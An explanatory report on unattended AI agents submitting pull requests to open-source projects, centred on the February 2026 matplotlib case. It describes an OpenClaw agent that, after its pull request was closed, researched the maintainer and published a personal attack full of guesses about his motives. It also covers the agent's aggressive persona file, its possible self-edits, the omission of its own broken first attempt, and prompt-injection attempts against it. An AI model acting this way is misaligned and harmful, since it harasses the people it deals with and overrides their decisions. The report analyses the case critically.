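# Unattended AI agents submitting pull requests and public comments to open-source projects

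## How open-source projects take contributions, and what an unattended agent is

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software, and many projects also let anyone propose a change to the original. Since early 2026, some of those proposals have come from AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. These agents find a bug, write a fix, submit it and reply to comments in public, with nobody checking each step. In February 2026, one such agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, who had closed its contribution. Projects designed their contribution process for people, and much of the friction with agents comes from parts of it that insiders take for granted.

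### From issue to merge

Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores code and hosts discussion about it. Work often begins with an issue, a public entry in the project's tracker that reports a bug or proposes a task and has a comment thread. An outsider who wants to fix the bug doesn't have permission to change the project's code, so they first make a fork. GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* describes a fork as a person's own copy of a repository (a project's files and their history), where they can make changes and propose them back to the original.

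A contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests* describes as a way to ask collaborators or the repository's administrator to review changes before merging them. The name confuses beginners, who feel that they are pushing something. Imperial College London's course page *Managing contributions to code* explains it as an invitation to the project to look at the changes and pull them in.

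Each pull request gets a public page that shows the changed lines alongside the old ones. Many projects run automated tests on the new code, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Then a person reviews it. The reviewer may ask questions or ask for changes, and the contributor adds further edits. Someone with the authority to do so then either merges the request, which makes the change part of the project, or closes it.

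That person is a maintainer, and often a volunteer. The introduction to the Open Source Initiative's *maintaine.rs 2025 edition* (2025), a collection of maintainers' stories, describes people who write code, review issues, merge pull requests, mentor newcomers, deal with friction in the community and keep up with security practice. They have to fit reviewing contributions around the rest of this work, often in their evenings.

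Even a good pull request from a stranger takes a maintainer's time. In *Respectful Open Source*, Nesbitt (2026) describes having a fix ready but deciding not to send it after seeing that the maintainer was already overwhelmed with issues and pull requests. Some people told Nesbitt to send it anyway, but Nesbitt answers that merging is the small part of the work. The maintainer also has to triage the request, review it, check that it doesn't break anything that used to work, reply, and manage the contributor's expectations. In an older survey reported in Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 44% of maintainers cited burnout as a reason for quitting or considering quitting, and 38% cited pay too low to make the work worthwhile.

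Open-source projects were under pressure before agents arrived. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes record growth in new developers, many of them beginners, as a possible burden on the projects they join. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), a comparison of AI policies at six open-source organisations, observes that AI makes contributions easier to produce but doesn't reduce the effort of trustworthy human review. LLVM, a large compiler project and one of the six, expects contributors to be confident that reviewing their work is "a good use of scarce maintainer time".

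### Good first issues

Projects reserve some easy tasks for newcomers. A maintainer can label a task "good first issue", which The Carpentries' *Managing issues* defines as one that needs no in-depth knowledge of the project. People can search for issues by this label, as GitHub's *Encouraging helpful contributions to your project with labels* explains, and a program can run the same search. The GitHub page also describes an algorithm that picks out approachable issues and displays them in various places, with labelled ones more likely to appear.

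*Issue labels*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts many of the tools behind cloud computing, advises maintainers to give extra help when they review a good first issue. They should answer questions, show the newcomer how to reproduce the bug, and teach enough about the project that the person can take on something harder next time. A maintainer could often fix the bug in less time than that takes, but the project benefits later if the newcomer comes back and becomes a regular contributor. LLVM bars contributors from using AI tools on its good first issues for this reason, because a correct patch from an agent closes the task without a newcomer learning from it.

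### Where projects keep their rules

Projects usually state their conditions for contributions in a contributing guide, often a file named CONTRIBUTING.md at the top of the repository and sometimes a page in the documentation. Matplotlib's guide, for example, lists bots and agents that interact directly with the project among its unacceptable uses of AI. A project can also put questions or checkboxes in a pull-request template, a form that fills the description box when someone opens a request on the website. After the February episode, Manita, who also contributes to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, proposed adding a checkbox on human verification to SymPy's template. SymPy had not adopted the proposal by early May 2026.

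A newer file, AGENTS.md, is written for coding agents. It typically contains commands for building and testing the project, style conventions, and sometimes limits on what an agent should do there. An OpenClaw agent also has a file called AGENTS.md in its own folder, which can cause confusion. That file belongs to whoever runs the agent, not to the project, and the two files may conflict.

Some projects also have contributors sign a licence agreement or certify that they have the right to submit the code. Manita and Amari point out that these documents, like codes of conduct and review practices, depend on a legally accountable person who can vouch for where the code came from and answer questions about it. An agent can complete the form, but it has no legal standing to warrant that it has the right to submit the code.

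### Four modes of AI contribution

"AI contribution" covers very different arrangements, and Manita and Amari separate four of them.

| Mode | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted human contribution | Serves as an aid to the author | Writes the change, submits it and remains responsible |
| AI-generated contribution | Produces substantive content | Reviews the content and submits it |
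| Semi-autonomous agent contribution | Works through a task of many steps | Approves the final submission |
| Autonomous agent contribution | Opens issues, pull requests or comments | Gives no meaningful approval to each action |

The labels in this scheme can overlap, because "AI-generated" describes where the text came from, while the agent modes describe how much a person controls. The word "meaningful" is also open to interpretation, since an operator who approves every action without reading it is in effect running an autonomous agent. Still, the last row describes a distinct situation, in which no human has looked at a public statement before it appears. This report covers only unattended agents, meaning agents working in that mode. An agent's operator is the person who sets it up and gives it its instructions and accounts.

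The modes look much alike from the outside. A maintainer sees only an account name, a time and some text. A fluent comment posted at three in the morning may come from an agent on a timer or from a person pasting out of a chat window. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, thought the matplotlib post looked like something an OpenClaw bot might do by itself, but added that an operator in full control could easily have prompted a bot to do it. Shambaugh, the maintainer whom the post attacked, had the operator's anonymous account and the timeline of the agent's activity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

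CNCF (2026) concluded from the first results of a survey that its maintainers will accept AI-generated code but want it disclosed, so that they can adjust how much effort they put into review. Disclosure depends on the honesty of the contributor, or of the contributor's operator.

### How an OpenClaw agent works

The matplotlib agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an AI agent running on the user's own machine. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a November 2025 weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer. It was first called ClawdBot, became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised a trademark concern, and became OpenClaw three days later. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a user's account of running an OpenClaw agent, describes the program as essentially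 a set of prompts, a connector between the model and the user's tools and accounts, and a timer.

The language model takes in text and produces text. The operator chooses the model. Weidener and colleagues list Claude, OpenAI's models, DeepSeek, Grok and locally run models as options. A process called the Gateway connects the model to the rest of the system. When the model outputs a tool request, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model outputs no more tool requests. According to OpenClaw's description of its runtime, the core tools read, write and edit files and execute commands. Command execution is the broadest because it can run any program on the machine.

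One such program is gh, GitHub's command-line tool. OpenClaw agents learn to use it from a "skill", a text file of instructions and sample commands. Steinberger's skill, *Github*, contains no code or password. The operator's GitHub login determines what an agent can do, and the accompanying security note advises giving that login as few permissions as possible. *GitHub Skill*, the version that shipped with OpenClaw in May 2026, also covers comments and reviews. If the login permits writing, an agent can read or post a comment with one command, and a posted comment is public immediately. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, installs a similar skill by default, Barclay's *Github*, which covers every step from issue to pull request.

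A model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so OpenClaw stores what should persist in plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* sets out the main ones:

- AGENTS.md holds operating rules.
- SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries.
- USER.md describes the person it works for.
- A dated log records each day, and MEMORY.md keeps what seems worth retaining for longer.

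When a session starts, OpenClaw copies the rules, the persona and the user's profile into the system prompt, the text that comes before any message. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a Northeastern University group that runs several of these agents, stresses that the agent does not choose whether to read SOUL.md, because its text is already in the prompt when the model starts to respond.

Both the operator and the agent can edit SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and to tell the user when it does. OpenClaw's guide to the file includes a prompt that operators can paste in to have the agent rewrite its own persona with strong opinions and without rules that sound corporate. The guide also warns that the tone must suit the setting in shared channels and public replies.

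The stock files also restrict public actions, though OpenClaw loosened these restrictions during 2026. Under the July version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the agent should ask before it sends emails, tweets or public posts, or does anything else that leaves the machine. Under the November version, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the agent may freely do whatever the user asked for, including posting, but should still ask before taking public actions the user did not request. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* changed in the same direction. Under the newer wording, an operator who gives the standing order "find bugs and open pull requests" has arguably requested every pull request in advance. Both wordings are only advice to the model, so firm limits have to come from the permissions on the tools and accounts.

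The timer lets the agent work with nobody there. In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described a scheduled turn (a "heartbeat") every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The default prompt told the model to read a short checklist file and reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. By default, OpenClaw sent the operator no message about the run. By November, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the developers had made heartbeats part of a general system of scheduled jobs, but a new installation still ran a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes. That check now reported to the owner by direct message.

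The operator pays the model's provider to run the agent, and none of that money goes to the people who review the output. The Hugging Face user spent over $400 on Claude in one week, though another model was available for $10 a month.

### One wake-up cycle

The matplotlib agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, described its routine on its blog, and its operator later described the set-up in an anonymous account that Shambaugh published. The two descriptions agree in outline, but nobody has verified the operator's account, and a model wrote the blog posts. The operator says they had the agent create scheduled reminders to use gh, GitHub's command-line tool, for nearly everything: checking mentions, discovering repositories, forking them, opening pull requests and responding to issues.

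A cycle starts when a reminder comes due. OpenClaw assembles the prompt, and the model issues commands to fetch what is new. Rathbun's *The Complexity of Community* (2026) gives the checklist for a run that repeats every 30 minutes: list all open pull requests, see whether the automated tests passed, read new comments, check the logs of any failures, and close requests older than seven days or turn them back into drafts.

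The comments, the checklist and the persona are all in the same prompt, and the model picks its next task from there, with no separate component to decide what matters. The task might be fixing a failing test, answering a maintainer's question or fixing a bug in a repository the agent has never touched.

If a test fails, the agent reads the log, edits the file in its fork, reruns the test and uploads the change, which automatically updates the pull request. If someone asks a question, it writes and posts a reply. The program does not pause for a person at this point unless the operator has set it up to. Rathbun's *Morning Later* (2026), a log of a few hours on 12 February, mentions pull requests being watched at seven projects, release notes added to one of them at SymPy, and small fixes completed for two more libraries. It also mentions warnings on several of the pull requests that the account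 was an OpenClaw model, and maintainers asking for clarity.

Finally, the agent records what it did. In the standard design, it writes in the daily log and adds anything that seems important to MEMORY.md, which later sessions use. This agent was also instructed to blog about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

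## The matplotlib case, from pull request to published attack

Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, noticed that a small operation in the library could run faster. Instead of fixing it himself, he opened issue 31130, which carried the "good first issue" label. He later explained that he spent more time describing the solution and running the benchmarks than the change would have taken, so that a beginner could contribute to a library with about 130 million downloads a month.

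### The pull request

A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which belonged to the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun, responded with pull request 31132. *The Agentic Smack-Down*, Fuqua's commentary on the GitHub thread, dates the request to Tuesday, 10 February 2026, while some press coverage puts it on Monday the 9th. The other records support the later date. The agent's own blog post about submitting the request is dated 10 February, and the request falls within a continuous 59-hour run of GitHub activity that Shambaugh found for the account, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning.

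The change concerned a routine operation in which matplotlib combines a list of horizontal positions and a list of vertical positions into a table with one point per row. NumPy, the numerical library that matplotlib builds on, has a function for this called column_stack. Given the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, it produces the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and writes the numbers to memory in the interleaved order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6.

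The faster version first calls vstack, which places one list above the other. NumPy can then copy each list as an unbroken block, so memory holds 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Next, .T transposes the table, swapping its rows and columns. NumPy does this by changing only the rule for finding each entry in memory, without moving any numbers. The result is the same three rows.

According to Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's log of the dispute, the time for the operation fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (millionths of a second). That saves 7.45 microseconds, or 36%, per call, so a program would have to make the call about 134,000 times to save one second. Fuqua's figure of perhaps 25 microseconds saved per call can't be right for this benchmark, because the whole call took only 20.63 microseconds before the change.

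The two versions are also not interchangeable everywhere. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026) describes a first attempt in which a script replaced all 52 uses of column_stack across 20 files. The agent hadn't tested the result locally, and matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately. In one place, the code joined a table of 19 rows and three columns to a plain list of 19 zeros. The original function adds such a list as a fourth column. The replacement adds it as a row, which causes an error because the table's rows have three numbers, not 19. The agent reduced the change to nine replacements in four files and reported that the tests now passed. The version it later described in its log changed three files.

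The same blog post lists when the substitution is safe, and it wrongly includes the case where both inputs are tables. Given two tables of three rows and two columns, column_stack puts them side by side to make one table of three rows and four columns, while the replacement makes one of two rows and six columns. The mistake may not have affected the reduced version, which passed the tests, but it suggests that a reviewer who asked the agent to explain its change might have received a wrong explanation.

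The maintainers later discussed the speed-up on its merits and dropped it. Shambaugh said the improvement was "too fragile / machine-specific" and not worth the effort. The agent's failed first attempt illustrates the fragility, since the fast version works only while the inputs keep the right shape, and someone editing nearby code later could break it without noticing. Differences of a few microseconds also depend on the processor, the NumPy version and the length of the lists, so a gain on one computer can shrink or disappear on another. The benchmark also times only the joining of the lists, not the later code that reads the resulting table, whose numbers now sit in a different order in memory. Shambaugh concluded that matplotlib wouldn't have merged this code from anybody.

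### The refusal

Shambaugh closed the request after looking at the submitter's profile, which linked to a website describing its owner as an OpenClaw AI agent. The profile also had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which Willison took as another sign, since OpenClaw and its earlier versions use crustaceans as their emblem. In his closing comment, Shambaugh cited the website, pointed to the discussion under the original issue and explained that "this issue is intended for human contributors", but he did not assess the code.

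*WTF*, Mossdorf's German news report on the case, dates the closure of the pull request to Wednesday, 11 February, the same date as the agent's attack post. According to Shambaugh's activity data, the attack came eight hours into the 59-hour run, so less than eight hours passed between the opening of the request and the attack. In the agent's log, that interval is two hours.

Shambaugh describes the closure as routine. He says matplotlib requires a human in the loop for any new code, who must be able to show that they understand the change. The written rule was less explicit. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* for version 3.10.5, which predates the episode, told people who used AI as an aid to make sure they fully understood their changes and could explain them. It also discouraged posting AI output as comments. The guide did not mention agents, and it described good first issues only as particularly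 suited to new contributors. Only the discussion under this issue made clear that it was for human newcomers.

In *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, Larson (2026) holds that matplotlib had a clear policy on generative AI and that the people behind the agent ignored it. There is some room to disagree about how clear the policy was. It plainly assumed a person who understood the code and answered for it, but at the time it did not use the word "agent". By June 2026, a newer edition of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* banned agents and warned that maintainers would close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues.

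### The post

After the pull request was closed, the agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's account and past contributions. It then wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its own website and linked to it from the closed pull request. Fuqua counts two comments with the link. One ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

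The post begins with a complaint that Shambaugh closed the request for reasons unrelated to the code. It then compares the agent's work with Shambaugh's, offers a theory of why he closed the request, and ends with an appeal to readers about who should get to contribute to open source. Shambaugh adds that the agent searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this".

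The table sorts the main claims in the post, together with the comparison in the agent's log and its comment in the thread.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI agent sent it, and found no fault in the code | Checkable, and true | The closing comment gave this reason and no technical one |
| Shambaugh had at least seven performance changes of his own merged, one of them a 25% gain | Checkable on GitHub | The count is the agent's, and the closure did not turn on the size of the gain |
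| Shambaugh hid other bots' comments on the issue | Checkable on GitHub | Matplotlib already discouraged AI-generated comments, so hiding them would be ordinary moderation |
| Shambaugh decided that AI agents aren't welcome | False as a claim about a personal decision | He was applying the project's policy, and another core member defended it in the thread |
| Shambaugh felt threatened, doubted his own value and was protecting a "little fiefdom" | Guess about motive | The agent offered no evidence of what he was thinking |
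| The closure was hurting matplotlib | False, though nobody had established this yet | The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth merging |

Much of the passage that Shambaugh reproduces is guesswork about his motives, which the agent presented with no more hesitation than the facts. It put an imagined thought in quotation marks, in which Shambaugh asks what his value is if an AI can do this work. But Shambaugh had found the speed-up, benchmarked it and left it for a stranger to submit, which someone anxious to keep performance work for himself is unlikely to have done.

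The comparison of percentages was probably more persuasive, because a reader could check it. Matplotlib had accepted a 25% improvement from Shambaugh but closed the agent's pull request for a 36% improvement. That looks like a double standard, but a percentage gain means little unless the reader knows how long the operation takes and how often a program runs it. A large percentage gain on a 20-microsecond call may matter less than a small one on a slow call. The agent also wrote "my 36% speedup" in its log, although Shambaugh had discovered the optimisation and described how to do it.

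The post also left out that the first version of the request had broken the build, which the agent had written on the same blog a day earlier. The agent insisted that Shambaugh had not closed the request because it "broke anything", which was true of the version he closed. Shambaugh complains more generally that the post ignored context and presented hallucinated details (plausible statements that a model makes up) as facts.

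### Replies in the thread

One core member of the project commented, "Oooh. AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." The longer replies perhaps took the agent's argument more seriously than it deserved. The discussion of the three-file change reached about 45 comments within days.

Tim Hoffmann, another core member, defended keeping good first issues for people who are learning how the project works. Fuqua also quotes his argument that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." The argument has little force against this one pull request, since three changed files are not much to review. It applies to a general rule of accepting such requests, which a project has to set before it knows how many agents will submit them.

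Shambaugh replied to the agent at length and rather gently. He wrote that speed was one of matplotlib's goals, along with trust, good communication, a manageable review load and a healthy community, and that the project had formed its norms when all its contributors were human. He called the post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed". He added that a contributor who disagreed with a decision should first ask for an explanation in a comment, and that the maintainers would have been happy to give one.

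Personal attacks like this would normally bring an immediate ban, but Shambaugh held off to see how an unprecedented situation would develop. He couldn't tell how much a person had directed the post, but he held whoever had deployed the agent responsible either way. He also asked AI agents to stop commenting on the project's AI policy, which the maintainers were still debating among themselves.

Shambaugh's reply included an argument specific to matplotlib. The library makes pictures for people to look at, and multimodal models (which take in images as well as text) process pictures very differently from the human eye, so many changes need a person to judge the result. He acknowledged that plenty of maintenance work doesn't affect the pictures, and the column_stack change was work of that sort. The reasons for refusing this pull request were therefore concern for newcomers and for reviewers'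 time.

### The apology and the days after it

After the attack post and the log, the agent published a third post about the dispute, also dated 11 February. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the text. In it, the agent admitted it had "crossed a line" and called its response "personal and unfair". It accepted that maintainers set limits for good reasons and that it should have asked for clarification. It also promised to apologise on the pull request, do better at reading project policies before contributing, and keep its replies focused on the work.

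The apology is short. It doesn't name Shambaugh or withdraw any specific claim, including the one about his insecurity. The attack post stayed online, which Shambaugh takes as a sign that no operator was paying attention. The operator, who later came forward anonymously, said their only response to news of the criticism had been to tell the agent to "act more professional".

The agent's apology was weaker evidence of what it would do next than a person's apology usually is. A model generates whatever text suits the prompt, and the promise would affect later sessions only if something in the agent's files preserved it. Shambaugh found no further attacks on individuals, but the agent kept submitting code across open-source projects, and on 12 February Willison described it as "still running riot".

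The agent also kept arguing about who was to blame. In a comment on its website's repository, it said its operator had told it only after the matplotlib incident not to waste tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) on arguments with maintainers. It then questioned what an operator could do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. Shambaugh found the comment confused, since it also described the agent as deploying itself, and he advised against reading much into it. The operator could have switched the agent off but left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and by 20 February the account was no longer active. He also asked GitHub to keep the account's pages online as a public record.

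### The public reaction

Shambaugh published his own account on Thursday, 12 February. The story went viral on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and within an hour or two somebody had created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN. Shambaugh thinks the creators were most likely opportunists with no connection to the agent.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet sided with the agent. That figure is his impression of the comments that reached him, and he was the target of the post, so it doesn't measure public opinion. More usefully, he observed that support generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where people had read his account or the full GitHub thread. He doesn't think the readers who sided with the agent were foolish, because the post was well written and emotionally forceful, and checking every claim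 would have taken far more work than reading it.

Some of the criticism had substance. A commenter named John, writing under Shambaugh's second post, saw a tension between Shambaugh's statements that the project had prepared the issue carefully for a beginner and that it wouldn't have merged the code anyway. John argued that a human newcomer would also have been annoyed at the wasted effort, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the affair by refusing the change on technical grounds. Another commenter, Iori, replied that a person whose change fails still gets feedback and learns from it, which answers the point about wasted effort reasonably well. Refusing on technical grounds would have been difficult in practice, because the maintainers reached their technical verdict only in later discussion. To give it at the time, they would have had to do the review that the policy was supposed to spare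 them.

Fuqua responds differently to the slogan about judging the code, arguing that a contribution begins a relationship in which the contributor is expected to answer questions about the code and fix it if it breaks. He is less convincing when he reports that the agent's code was fine "by all accounts", given what the maintainers later concluded about it.

Two commenters on Shambaugh's third post said visitors had tried to disrupt the agent by filling its GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. One of them also reported many attempts at prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. If they are right, the string may explain why safety filters often ended the conversation when Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case. This had puzzled him, and he attributed it to the sensitivity of the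 subject.

The total burden on Shambaugh is hard to measure. He spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his first post so that an accurate version would be available before the agent's version became established. He then wrote three more posts, gave interviews, and assembled the activity data. The Casualty Actuarial Society, which interviewed him the following month, wrote that he had given up a great deal of privacy by coming forward.

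He thinks the effort worked, "for now", and credits his unusual preparation. He knew that an AI agent had written the post, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He understood how OpenClaw worked, and he had already arranged for data brokers to remove his personal details and frozen his credit reports. Another volunteer might have had none of these advantages.

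Other accounts were more careful about what had been established. The AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page lists the case as incident 1373, with "allegedly" in the title. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned that no one could tell from public information whether an agent had acted alone or a person was pretending to be one. That fairly described the evidence in the first week, before the operator came forward.

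### The Ars Technica retraction

The 404 Media report was mainly about a second problem, invented quotations in an article on the dispute. The technology site Ars Technica published the article on Friday, 13 February, without contacting Shambaugh. It attributed several quotations to his blog that he had neither said nor written. In one, he supposedly warned that even inaccurate content about a person can become part of "a persistent public record".

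Ars Technica withdrew the article later the same day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed in a note that an AI tool had generated the quotations, called this "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, took responsibility. He said he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had mistakenly quoted a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog post as Shambaugh's own words. He also said that humans had written the text of the article.

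The fabrication came from a reporter who used a chatbot, failed to check its output against the source, and published the result under his own name. Neither MJ Rathbun nor any other unattended agent was involved. Shambaugh saw the aftermath as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments under the statement, and the publication had a reputation to repair. None of this pressure applied to an anonymous agent whose operator had not yet come forward.

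Shambaugh reported that some people also misread the retraction, taking its vague reference to standards as doubt about the attack itself. He worried that others would do the same, so he asked Ars Technica to restore the original text and give the specific reason for withdrawing it. Longterm Wiki misdescribes the agent's apology. The summary above its copy describes a user who has made peace with matplotlib's interface and offers tips for working with it.

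## What led the agent to write the attack

Six days after the attack, the person running MJ Rathbun published an anonymous account on the agent's website. This account is the main source on how they set up and supervised the agent. Shambaugh points out that they had an incentive to play down their part, and the only independent record is the agent's public activity.

### The operator's account

The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Their instructions to the agent were: "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs." The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This also makes it hard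 to tell which model wrote the attack.

Besides the scheduled GitHub jobs, the operator told the agent to build a website, blog frequently about its work, reflect on improvements, and document its engagement on GitHub. A post about the closed pull request was therefore within its assigned work. The operator's instructions don't as easily explain why the post attacked a person.

Most of the operator's day-to-day messages to the agent were short, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told the operator about a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". These replies may matter more than anything in the agent's personality file, because the agent had been bringing comments to a person and that person told it to stop.

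The operator says they did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile and did not review the post before it went up. Between these two denials, the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is literally an admission. A "not" is probably missing, since the statements on either side are denials and "or" fits a negative sentence better than a positive one. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the passage as a denial, and Shambaugh reads it that way too, but the sentence is too garbled to count as evidence for either side.

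In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator accepts that the agent would take up maintainers' time, and reasons that "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account." The operator had foreseen that maintainers might refuse a pull request, but not what the agent might do in response.

### The personality file

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. The agent's last blog post contains the same text without the final few lines. The match only weakly confirms the published file, because the operator controlled both sources.

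The table lists the lines that could be relevant to a refusal. It pairs each with the most similar text in OpenClaw's default template or its *SOUL.md personality guide*, which offers a prompt for giving an agent a sharper persona.

| Line in the agent's file | Nearest stock text | Possible effect after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | The template has "You're becoming someone" | Gives the agent a status that a refusal contradicts |
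| "Don't stand down", even if humans or AI "bully or intimidate you" | None | Makes a closed request something to resist, and a maintainer a possible bully |
| "Have strong opinions" and stop hedging | Guide | Favours a firm verdict on someone's motives over an admission of not knowing |
| "Call things out" | Guide | Invites open criticism |
| "Be resourceful" and search before asking | Template | Encourages research, including research on a person |
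| "Champion Free Speech" | None | Makes publishing a matter of principle |
| "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | The template protects private things | Leaves the model to decide what counts as being an asshole |

The heading "Call things out" is harsher than the text below it, which reads, "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", and favours charm over cruelty. "You" presumably means the operator, so the agent is meant to warn its own user, not criticise strangers in public. But a model could easily apply the heading more widely than that.

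The "only real rule" against being an asshole is also weaker than it looks. The agent's post presented the closure as prejudice, and exposing prejudice could seem fair, even admirable. The ban on leaking private information didn't cover Shambaugh's contribution history, which was public.

Six lines of the file closely follow the prompt in OpenClaw's guide, in places word for word. The prompt, written for the operator to send, includes "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so". The agent's file swaps the pronouns, as would happen if a model had rewritten the operator's request as its own statement. The guide is undated, so its prompt could instead have been copied from the file, or both could come from an earlier text.

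If the operator did paste in that prompt, it might also explain what Rathbun's file leaves out, because it tells the agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate. The default template, in the July copy of OpenClaw's documentation, tells agents to be careful with "anything public", to ask before acting externally when in doubt, and to remember that they are guests. The warning about external actions was in the template by 23 February, when Skills421's *Interview with creator of OpenClaw* included a copy. Rathbun's file has none of these instructions, and nothing about maintainers, project rules or what to do when someone says no.

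However, the agent didn't reliably follow the file's instructions. The file required brevity, but the agent wrote 1,100 words. It also required the agent to read the documentation first, but the agent promised in its apology to do better at reading project policies. Instructions in a prompt make some responses more likely, but a model can follow one instruction and ignore the next.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its safety training). In an interview with Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he argues that the file describes a recognisably human frame of mind, and that the internet has plenty of examples of people lashing out in that state. A model that plays the role consistently may lash out too. One commenter on Hacker News called furious posts about rejected changes a "time-honored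 tradition" in free software.

Another commenter in that thread objected to calling the agent misaligned. The commenter argued that calling out discrimination is a human value that AI companies reinforce in training, and that the agent went wrong because it misunderstood why Shambaugh had closed the request. This explains the complaint about prejudice well, but it is a weaker explanation for the passages on Shambaugh's supposed insecurity, which would have been unsupported guesses even if he had been prejudiced.

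### Moltbook and the agent's edits to its own file

The operator singled out "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" and said they couldn't tell when those lines had appeared or changed. Early on, they had connected the agent to Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post and comment. "I assume that is where some configuration drift occurred," they wrote, in a passage quoted on Hacker News.

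This could have happened without further action by the operator. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, an OpenClaw agent that follows the site's installation instructions adds Moltbook to its regular checklist. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches a set of steps from Moltbook's server and follows them. The steps include reading the feed, so the posts become part of the model's prompt. If the agent then edits SOUL.md, OpenClaw loads the edited version in the next session.

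Some of the material available to Rathbun was hostile to humans. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) describes posts on an agent network that present human control over agents as illegitimate and people as obstacles to agents' autonomy. It is not known whether Rathbun read any of these posts.

The two lines the operator picked out seem unlikely to have come from drift, because both look as if a person typed them. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", which a model would rarely do. In Shambaugh's copy of the file, "Don't stand down" is the only entry with curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's post also had curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight ones, and took this as a sign that the operator had used a word processor. Neither clue is conclusive, since a model can copy a misspelling from something it has read, and apostrophes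 can change when text moves between programs.

The file also included an instruction to tell the user about any edit. If the agent wrote those lines, it either didn't follow that instruction or sent a notice that the operator missed or forgot.

Research on self-editing agents gives the idea only limited support. *MicroVerse* (2026) let 25 simulated agents on a grid with limited access to water revise their own identity profiles, and recorded the changes. It cautions that a changed profile doesn't by itself show that an agent's actions have changed. In a small test, *Layered Mutability* (2026) replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the cautious version. The agent's behaviour didn't return to its starting point. If Rathbun worked in a similar way, its logs and MEMORY.md could have shaped the attack as much as SOUL.md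 did, and an accurate copy of SOUL.md would be only part of the explanation.

### What the activity record can show

The best evidence that doesn't depend on the operator is the timing of the agent's activity. Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed Shambaugh how to extract the timing data from GitHub, and Shambaugh assembled a fuller dataset. In Shambaugh's analysis, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, throughout the 59-hour stretch in which the attack post appeared.

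No one works at a keyboard for 59 hours straight, so the record is strong evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence about who decided on any particular post. Shambaugh told Weiss that the attack took up only an hour or two of that time, and that someone could have been directing the agent for part of it.

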